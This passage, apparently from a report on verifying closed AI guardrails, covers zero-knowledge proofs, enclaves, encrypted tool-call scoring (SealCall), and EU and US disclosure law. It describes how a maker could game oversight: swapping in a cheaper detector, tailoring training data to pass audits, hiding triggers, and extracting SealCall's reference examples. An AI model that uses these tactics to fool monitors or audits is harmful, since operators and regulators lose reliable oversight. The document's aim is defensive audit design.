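| NanoZK (projected) | GPT-2, smallest version | 14 minutes, or 2 with 12 graphics processors | About 83 KB |

The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only a rough guide. Wang also extrapolated the NanoZK row from tests on an ordinary processor, which measured complete layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width. Checking a NanoZK proof for GPT-2 would take an estimated 30 seconds with 12 processor threads.

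The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, a plausible size for a small text classifier. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, is closer in size to the model in the zkLLM row. On these figures, a maker would need roughly 20 seconds to prove one verdict from a small classifier and several minutes to prove one from a larger model. Copilot Studio waits one second for a verdict, so the proof would arrive too late to affect that call.

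The maker can instead return the verdict immediately and prove it later if the operator asks. Suppose a maker secretly answers 1% of calls with a cheaper detector. If the operator asks for proofs of 300 past calls picked at random, there is a 95% chance that the cheaper detector answered at least one of them, and the maker can't produce a valid proof for that call. At zkGPT's speed, 300 proofs would take less than two hours. The maker must not know in advance which calls the operator will pick, or it could use the right detector only for those.

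These proofs protect only the maker's secrets. Wang points out that the provider still reads the prompt in plain text, as with any ordinary cloud service.

For a rule engine, a maker may be able to prove more than single verdicts. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a secret system obeys a public rule in every situation it can reach, a certainty no test set can offer. For a payment guardrail, the rule could be "never release a payment above the limit before someone approves it". But Berrang and colleagues tried the method only on network protocols and a scheduler. Within two hours it handled about 4,000 possible states in general, or about two million for systems written as simple linear rules. The method also needs a rule that can be stated exactly, which isn't possible for a rule about whether a message is threatening. The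 maker also has to choose the public rule carefully, because a very detailed one could give away the design.

### Proving that a hidden model's confidence is honest

Gong and colleagues point out that a proof of correct computation does not necessarily show that the committed weights are meaningful. To prove something about a detector's quality, its maker has to prove the result of a test.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, do this for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They were worried that institutions could misuse uncertainty. For example, a lender could train its model to be artificially unsure about applicants it wants to avoid, sending them into a long manual review. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal this, because the model still gives the right answer for each applicant. A detector's maker could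 similarly make the detector unsure about messages in one dialect, so that they wait for a human reviewer while other messages go straight through.

Confidential Guardian detects this with a zero-knowledge proof in three stages.

1. The maker commits to the model. For each item in a reference set, it proves which answer the model gives and with what confidence.
2. The proof sorts the items into bins by confidence, such as 20–30%, and adds up the confidence and the number of correct answers in each bin. All these totals stay hidden.
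3. For each bin, the proof compares the share of correct answers with the average confidence. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

Suppose one bin contains 40 items with an average confidence of 25%, and the model is right about 34 of them, or 85%. The gap is 60 percentage points, so the model fails if the limit is 10.

In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier to be unsure only about willow trees. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 83.98% to 83.92%, but the gap in the affected bin was 58 points. For small models that classify tables of personal data, the proof took less than a second per reference item, so 1,000 items would take about 12 minutes at most. For a medium-sized image model, they estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per item. At that rate, 1,000 items would take almost four days.

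The method can't find a problem that the reference set doesn't cover. When the researchers removed the affected items from the set, the gap became much harder to see. An auditor who forgot to include the dialect would pass the dishonest detector. A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty, since many models are badly calibrated by accident.

### Certified at 99%, accurate under 30%

A provider's proof of facts about a hidden model, such as its accuracy, can mislead if the provider knows the test items before committing to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a provider can prepare training data that makes the model do well on those items and badly on everything else. In one case, a model achieved over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

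The provider can do this without breaking any cryptography. It trains the model correctly on the prepared data, the commitment is binding, and the proof is valid. But the proof doesn't show how the model will do on future items, which is what the customer wants to know. A proof of training doesn't help, because the manipulation is in the data. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't reliably reveal it either. Luck and colleagues prepared training sets that common statistical tests often couldn't distinguish from the audit data.

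They then examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Three of the six had no protection against prepared data. The descriptions of the other three omit details needed to judge them, such as when the provider sees the test data, but suggest using public test sets, which would expose the schemes.

The main experiments used decision trees on tabular data such as loan and census records, and the experiments on neural networks were only preliminary. Nobody has yet shown a gap this large for a guardrail, but the conditions for one are common. Many comparisons of detectors use public collections of prompts, and a large neural network can easily memorise a few thousand prompts.

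The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose changes the order of events:

1. The maker commits to the model.
2. Only then does the auditor draw test items at random, independently of the model and its training data, and reveal them.
3. The maker proves how the committed model did on these items.

Because the model is already fixed, the maker can no longer adapt it to the test. The auditor can also state how far the result may be from the truth. Suppose the customer wants an error rate of at most *t*, and the auditor tests *n* items and accepts a measured rate of up to *t* + *δ*. A model whose true rate is above *t* + 2*δ* then passes with a probability of at most

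2*e*^(−2*nδ*²)

With *n* = 10,000 and *δ* = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. If the customer wants an error rate of at most 5%, the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to 7%, and a model with a true rate above 9% almost never passes. To halve *δ*, the auditor needs four times as many items. For a detector, the auditor has to measure the error rate separately on harmful and harmless items.

Zero-knowledge proofs make such a test slow. If each proof took as long as zkGPT's, 10,000 items would take two and a half days. At zkLLM's upper limit of 15 minutes each, they would take more than three months on one machine. In Jin and colleagues' setup, Llama Guard 3 would process 10,000 items in about an hour and a half. An auditor using an enclave can also record the detector's fingerprint before revealing the first test item. The same precaution would improve a confidential audit that uses no cryptography.

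Luck and colleagues' guarantee covers only data of the same kind as the auditor's sample, which is a problem for detectors because attackers deliberately change their wording to differ from such samples. The auditor also needs new items for every audit, as in ordinary testing.

None of this rules out a hidden trigger, since even 10,000 random items are unlikely to contain the secret phrase. A proof of training would show only that the maker followed the declared procedure on data that nobody else has seen, and the trigger could be in that data. Such proofs are also feasible only for simple models, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

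### Scoring a query that the maker can't read

Protecting the operator's secrets, rather than the maker's, requires a different technique, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. SealCall, which checks an agent's tool calls before they run, uses it to hide the operator's data from the company doing the checking. Luo and colleagues divide the work among three domains.

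| Domain | What it does | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution | Runs the agent and proposes the tool call | The task, the call and the history |
| User control | Encrypts the query, decrypts the result and decides | The same, and the decrypted scores |
| Audit service | Scores the encrypted query | Only encrypted data, its format and the timing of requests |

The control program turns the task, the proposed call and the relevant history into a list of numbers *z* and encrypts it. The service holds encrypted lists *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, each made from a known unsafe call. It multiplies the query with each of them and returns the encrypted results. The control program decrypts these similarities and blocks the call if the highest one reaches the threshold *τ*:

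block if max(*z*·*p*₁, *z*·*p*₂, …) ≥ *τ*

With the threshold set for the best balance of precision and recall, SealCall had an F1 score of 0.840 on 1,252 calls from public collections and blocked 11% of the safe ones. With 256 numbers per list and 16 reference examples, encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds on average. That is roughly 9,000 times slower than the same calculation without encryption, which takes about 19 microseconds. The slowdown matters less because preparing the query already took almost half a second. Encryption never changed a decision in 760 comparisons.

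An ordinary linear classifier given the same input was better at scoring calls than comparison with reference examples. It reached 0.913, and its encrypted version took only 0.043 seconds in the timing test. The advantage of reference examples is that a person can look up the unsafe call that most resembled the blocked one.

That same feature makes SealCall a poor choice for a maker who wants to keep its detector secret. Each similarity is a sum of products, so whoever holds the decryption key can send chosen lists instead of real calls and work out the reference examples from the answers. With 256 numbers per list, 256 queries would be enough. The control program also prepares the query and applies the threshold, so the operator needs those parts of the detector too. Luo and colleagues treat the control program as trusted, and suggest that a maker who needs more protection use a protocol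 that reveals only the final prediction.

Encryption doesn't prove that the service ran the detector either. The service could skip the calculation and return an encrypted false score, and the operator would decrypt it without noticing that it was false. Luo and colleagues assume that the service follows the procedure and only tries to read the data. If the service might be dishonest, the operator would also need a proof that it calculated the score correctly.

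### Choosing a technique

For most closed detectors, an enclave with an auditor's signed fingerprint is currently the most practical choice. It adds a fraction of a second to each check, works for large models, and can hide the operator's text from the detector's maker and the detector's weights from the operator. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for small detectors, occasional checks of past verdicts, or customers who don't trust any chip maker. With either method, the detector's maker should commit to the detector before the auditor reveals the test items.

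| Technique | Claim proved | What stays secret | Cost | Remaining trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment alone | The maker fixed one detector by a certain date | The whole detector | Almost none | The maker uses that detector for customers |
| Enclave with a public guardrail (Proof-of-Guardrail) | Execution | The agent | 25–38% more time, 18.5 times the hourly machine cost | Chip maker, cloud provider, wrapper program, outside services |
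| Enclave with an audited fingerprint | Execution and identity | The detector, except from the auditor | Probably similar, plus an audit of every version | As above, and the auditor |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a verdict | Execution, and identity if an auditor signed the commitment | The weights | About 22 seconds at GPT-2's size, up to 15 minutes at 13 billion parameters | The cryptography, and the auditor for quality |
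| Zero-knowledge test result, with the commitment first | Average quality on the auditor's kind of data | The weights and training data | One proof per test item, for thousands of items | The test items resemble real traffic |
| Confidential Guardian | Calibration on a reference set | The weights | Under 1 second per item for small models, an estimated 333 for a medium-sized image model | The reference set covers every relevant group |
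| Homomorphic encryption (SealCall) | None | The operator's text, from the maker | 0.176 seconds per scoring | The service calculates honestly, and the key holder doesn't extract the reference examples |

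## To whom can the law make a maker disclose the design?

An auditor's certificate, an enclave or a cryptographic proof helps only if the maker agrees to provide it. If the maker refuses, the law can sometimes force a disclosure, usually a confidential one. Neither EU law nor the new laws in California and Illinois require a guardrail's maker to publish its weights or rules. The table shows who can obtain which information.

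| Recipient | Legal basis | What the recipient can get | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | California's SB 53 | A safety framework, with secrets removed | Large frontier developers |
| A customer | EU AI Act, Article 25 | Information and technical access under a written agreement | Suppliers to high-risk AI systems |
| An assessor | EU Cyber Resilience Act | An unpublished technical file | Makers of firewalls, intrusion detectors and some other products |
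| A regulator | EU AI Act, Article 74 | Documents and training data, and source code as a last resort | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| A court or data protection authority | EU data protection law | The information a company claims is secret | Whoever controls an automated decision about a person |

### Is a guardrail a "safety component"?

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined that term in July 2026. A part of a product or AI system now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

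A detector that stops a medical chatbot from recommending a lethal dose fits these words, because it is part of an AI system and its purpose is to protect health. The detector that blocks the email with the internal price list doesn't fit, because a leaked price list puts nobody's safety at risk.

A guardrail that meets the definition is high-risk only if it also belongs to a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess, such as a medical device or a lift, or helps to run critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity or road traffic. Most chatbots meet neither condition. A plain list of rules may not count as an AI system at all, because the Act's definition requires a system that infers how to produce its outputs.

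The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Critical Infrastructure*, exclude, for example, a tool that watches a power grid's communication networks for intruders, because its only purpose is cybersecurity. A detector that looks only for prompt injection in a grid company's AI agent would probably be outside the definition for the same reason. A guardrail that stops an agent from shutting down a water pump is harder to exclude, because the draft covers systems that control or supervise another system with a safety function, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

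The European Commission's examples leave the boundary unclear. They exclude a system that predicts power cuts and only warns the control centre, partly because it doesn't act by itself, but include one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns. They also exclude a maintenance tool because traffic systems can function without it. But the Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". Almost any guardrail fits that description, so a maker shouldn't count on this exclusion until the guidelines are final.

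The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, recruitment, credit and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a guardrail would be such a change.

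### What a supplier owes its customer

A guardrail's maker can have duties under the Act even if the guardrail isn't high-risk. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and buys a closed guardrail to check what the software tells recruiters. The ranking software is high-risk, and the Act calls the company that sells it the provider. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider and the guardrail's maker must have a written agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), this duty extends to any third party whose tools, services, components or processes go into a high-risk system.

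The article doesn't list what the agreement must contain. The provider could reasonably ask for error rates by category, known weaknesses, notice of updates and a test account. It would have trouble arguing that it needs the weights if outside tests and a confidential audit already give it enough evidence.

Suppliers that offer a tool to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has such a licence, but OpenAI made it by further training a general model, so the exemption may not cover it.

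It is uncertain how far trade secrets limit the agreement. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets but refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, while the supplier's duty is in paragraph 4. Paragraph 3 doesn't require any disclosure, so the numbering may be a drafting mistake. According to a recital reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suppliers should help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets". Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals can't override its articles. A maker can probably still protect genuine secrets, since the EU has a separate law on them, but calling information secret may not be enough to withhold it.

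Under paragraph 2, a hospital becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a general chat guardrail so that the guardrail becomes high-risk. The original maker must supply adequate technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Unlike paragraph 4, paragraph 2 exempts a maker that clearly states that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of sale could be enough, so a hospital should check for one before buying.

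The European Union also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum for this group of offences at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new entry refers to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention component suppliers. The maker of a learned detector is probably itself a provider of an AI system, but the maker of a plain rule list might escape the fine.

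### What regulators can see

National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, can see much more than customers. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the provider of a high-risk system must give them full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and test data, as far as their task requires. They can get the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if two conditions hold:

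1. They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
2. They have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or those have proved insufficient.

A regulator can demand training data before source code, even though training data is one of the parts a detector's maker has most reason to hide. The article doesn't mention weights, which aren't source code in the ordinary sense. A maker could dispute whether they count as documentation.

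The duty to disclose falls on the provider of the high-risk system, which can't hand over training data it never received from a supplier. The written agreement should therefore require the guardrail's maker to answer the regulator directly. That would give the regulator what it needs without showing the provider the design.

The European Commission's AI Office has separate powers over companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, except for medical devices, critical infrastructure and some other uses. The powers would cover a company that makes a chatbot, the model behind it and its guardrails. The office can demand access and explanations, inspect business premises and appoint outside auditors. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay to enforce its orders.

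Officials and outside assessors must keep what they learn confidential. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* explicitly covers source code, except in cases set out in the EU's trade secrets law, such as when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. In AI Office cases, a company under investigation can see the file against it, but only on terms that protect other companies' business secrets. An operator therefore shouldn't be able to get its supplier's design this way, although the AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

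Confidentiality rules don't stop a company from claiming too much as a trade secret. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) warns that trade secrecy claims make the Act harder to enforce. But the regulator, unlike a customer, can read the disputed material and judge the claim.

### A ban that depends on guardrails

Another part of the AI Act will require evidence about guardrails a year earlier. From 2 December 2026, the European Union will ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of a system with other purposes also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without major technical changes.

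The recitals list "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters among the possible safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable attempts to bypass them into account. A company that puts a closed guardrail on an image generator will therefore need evidence that the guardrail works, including against people who reword their requests. A vendor's marketing claims would be a poor defence against fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

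The duty falls on the image generator's provider, so the maker of a separate guardrail has to supply the evidence only if a contract requires it. Testing may itself be a crime if the tester tries to make a system produce child abuse material. Under the recitals, testing for compliance is acceptable where national law provides a defence, so an auditor should check that law first.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act apply?

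The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and hardware, most of which apply from 11 December 2027. It covers software components that companies sell separately, so it very probably covers a sealed copy of a guardrail that runs on an operator's machines. It probably doesn't cover a guardrail that exists only as a hosted service, because it includes remote processing only if a product needs that processing to work and the product's maker designed it or is responsible for it. If the guardrail's maker also sells a plug-in that depends on its hosted detector, the Act could cover both.

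The Act lets most makers assess their own products, but it puts firewalls and intrusion detection or prevention systems in a class of "important" products that need an outside assessment. Whether a product belongs in that class depends on its core function. A gateway that blocks an agent's connections to suspicious addresses looks much like a firewall. A prompt injection detector resembles an intrusion detector, though it examines text rather than network traffic. A classifier for insults has neither function, even if its maker advertises it as an "AI firewall".

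The assessor examines a technical file on the product's design, security risks and tests. The maker keeps this file available for regulators but doesn't have to publish it. Laboratory certifications of older security products work in much the same way. Makers of open-source products in this class can assess their own products if they publish the file, so a maker who wants to keep the file secret has to pay for an outside assessment.

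This assessment covers security flaws, such as a way for an intruder to switch the guardrail off, so a guardrail could pass and still miss half of all harmful prompts. The European Union's Omnibus links the Cyber Resilience Act to the AI Act only on cybersecurity. A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

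### What can a blocked user demand?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer had failed an automated credit check. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had done the check, how it had reached its result, but the firm claimed that this was a trade secret. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

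The Court held that the company must explain to the person, in terms they can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The company could instead explain how different data would have changed the result. American lenders have to explain less, because the reasons they give don't have to show how a factor counted.

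If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

A user whose prompt a guardrail has blocked can rely on this ruling only if the decision used their own data, was made by software without meaningful human involvement, and had legal or similarly serious effects. A chatbot's refusal to answer one question will rarely qualify, and neither will the block on the price-list email. A guardrail that freezes someone's salary payment might qualify, and so might a series of flags that automatically closes the account a freelancer needs for work.

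The request normally goes to the company that decides why and how to use the data, which is usually the operator. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be the decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. A guardrail's maker could be in SCHUFA's position if operators automatically follow the guardrail's verdicts. However, a maker that only processes data on the operator's instructions would have a good argument that the operator must answer the request.

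A message is easier to change than a credit history, so a maker could reasonably ask the authority to approve a general explanation that leaves out the exact limits, such as "the payment went to a new recipient and was far above your usual amounts".

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American example of compulsory publication. It requires large developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the removed text was really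 a trade secret.

SB 53 does not cover a company that makes only guardrails. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than a text classifier needs, and it requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. If such a developer relies on an outside guardrail, the framework may describe the guardrail's role, but the law gives the public no right to see the guardrail's design.

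In September 2026 California added two laws about the people who check AI. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to develop a procedure by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the text on GovBuddy. These organizations may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result, and they must remain free from the companies' control. The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

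Under SB 813, hiring a verification organization is voluntary. The law defines AI broadly enough for a guardrail's maker to hire one, and the audit could help the maker in court as relevant but not conclusive evidence. These organizations must submit yearly reports on their own methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require the reports to include any client's error rates. The organizations may also redact trade secrets, under a rule that closely follows SB 53's.

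Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. Like SB 53, it is aimed at frontier developers, but it could indirectly affect a separate guardrail maker, because an auditor judging a developer's safeguards may need evidence about those the developer buys. If the purchase contract doesn't give the auditor access, the developer may only be able to offer the maker's own claims.

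American courts can order disclosure from makers that these state laws don't cover. If someone sues over harm that a guardrail should have prevented, the parties can demand relevant documents, even from a company that isn't part of the case. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can limit who sees a trade secret, for example to the lawyers and their experts. But this disclosure comes only after a lawsuit has begun, so it doesn't help an operator that is choosing a guardrail.

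### What the contract has to supply

For an ordinary chatbot or office agent, these laws give the operator little or no right to inspect a guardrail it has bought. Even for high-risk systems, Article 25 leaves the details of the agreement to the parties. The European Commission's text allows the AI Office to publish free model contract terms, which operators of other systems could adapt. An operator's contract needs to include at least a right to audit, notice of incidents, and access to the design if the maker goes out of business.

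The contract should list what an auditor may inspect, because a vague phrase like "reasonable access" can lead to a dispute just when the operator needs an answer. For a detector, the list could include the weights, the thresholds, the training data, the record of changes and the program that serves customers. The operator should choose the auditor, but the maker should be able to object to a competitor or anyone with a conflict of interest. Audits could take place once a year and after any serious failure. The contract should give the same rights to regulators and to auditors whom the law requires the operator to hire, and it should promise that they can receive the maker's secrets without passing them to the operator.

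**Incident notice.** A maker with many customers will often learn of a new bypass before any one of them does. The contract could require the maker to notify the operator within 24 hours if someone steals the weights, finds a reliable bypass in a serious category, or causes a failure that lets items through unchecked. The notice should state the affected versions and dates so that the operator can recheck messages from that period. It doesn't have to include the wording of the attack, which could leak from any one of hundreds of customers.

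Operators also have deadlines for reporting incidents. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The contract should therefore also require the maker to help investigate, because the operator may be unable to explain a closed detector's failure without help.

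In escrow, the maker deposits the design with an independent agent, who releases it only after events named in the contract, such as the maker's bankruptcy or the end of the service. Software buyers have long used this for source code, but source code alone won't run a learned detector. The deposit must also include the weights, thresholds, text-preparation program and installation instructions, and be updated with every version. If the training data is too dangerous to deposit, the maker can keep it and publish a cryptographic commitment to it.

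The operator might not discover that a deposit is incomplete until it needs the detector. An auditor should install the deposited detector and compare its results with those of the live service on a few hundred items. The contract must also limit what the operator may do after a release. It could allow the operator to run the detector for a year while it looks for a replacement, but not to sell or publish it. For a detector of weapons instructions, even that may be too risky, and the agent could instead release it to another company to host for existing customers.

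A large bank may be able to negotiate all of this, but a small developer who accepts the standard terms of a free moderation service can't. The developer will have to rely on outside tests or choose a detector with published weights.
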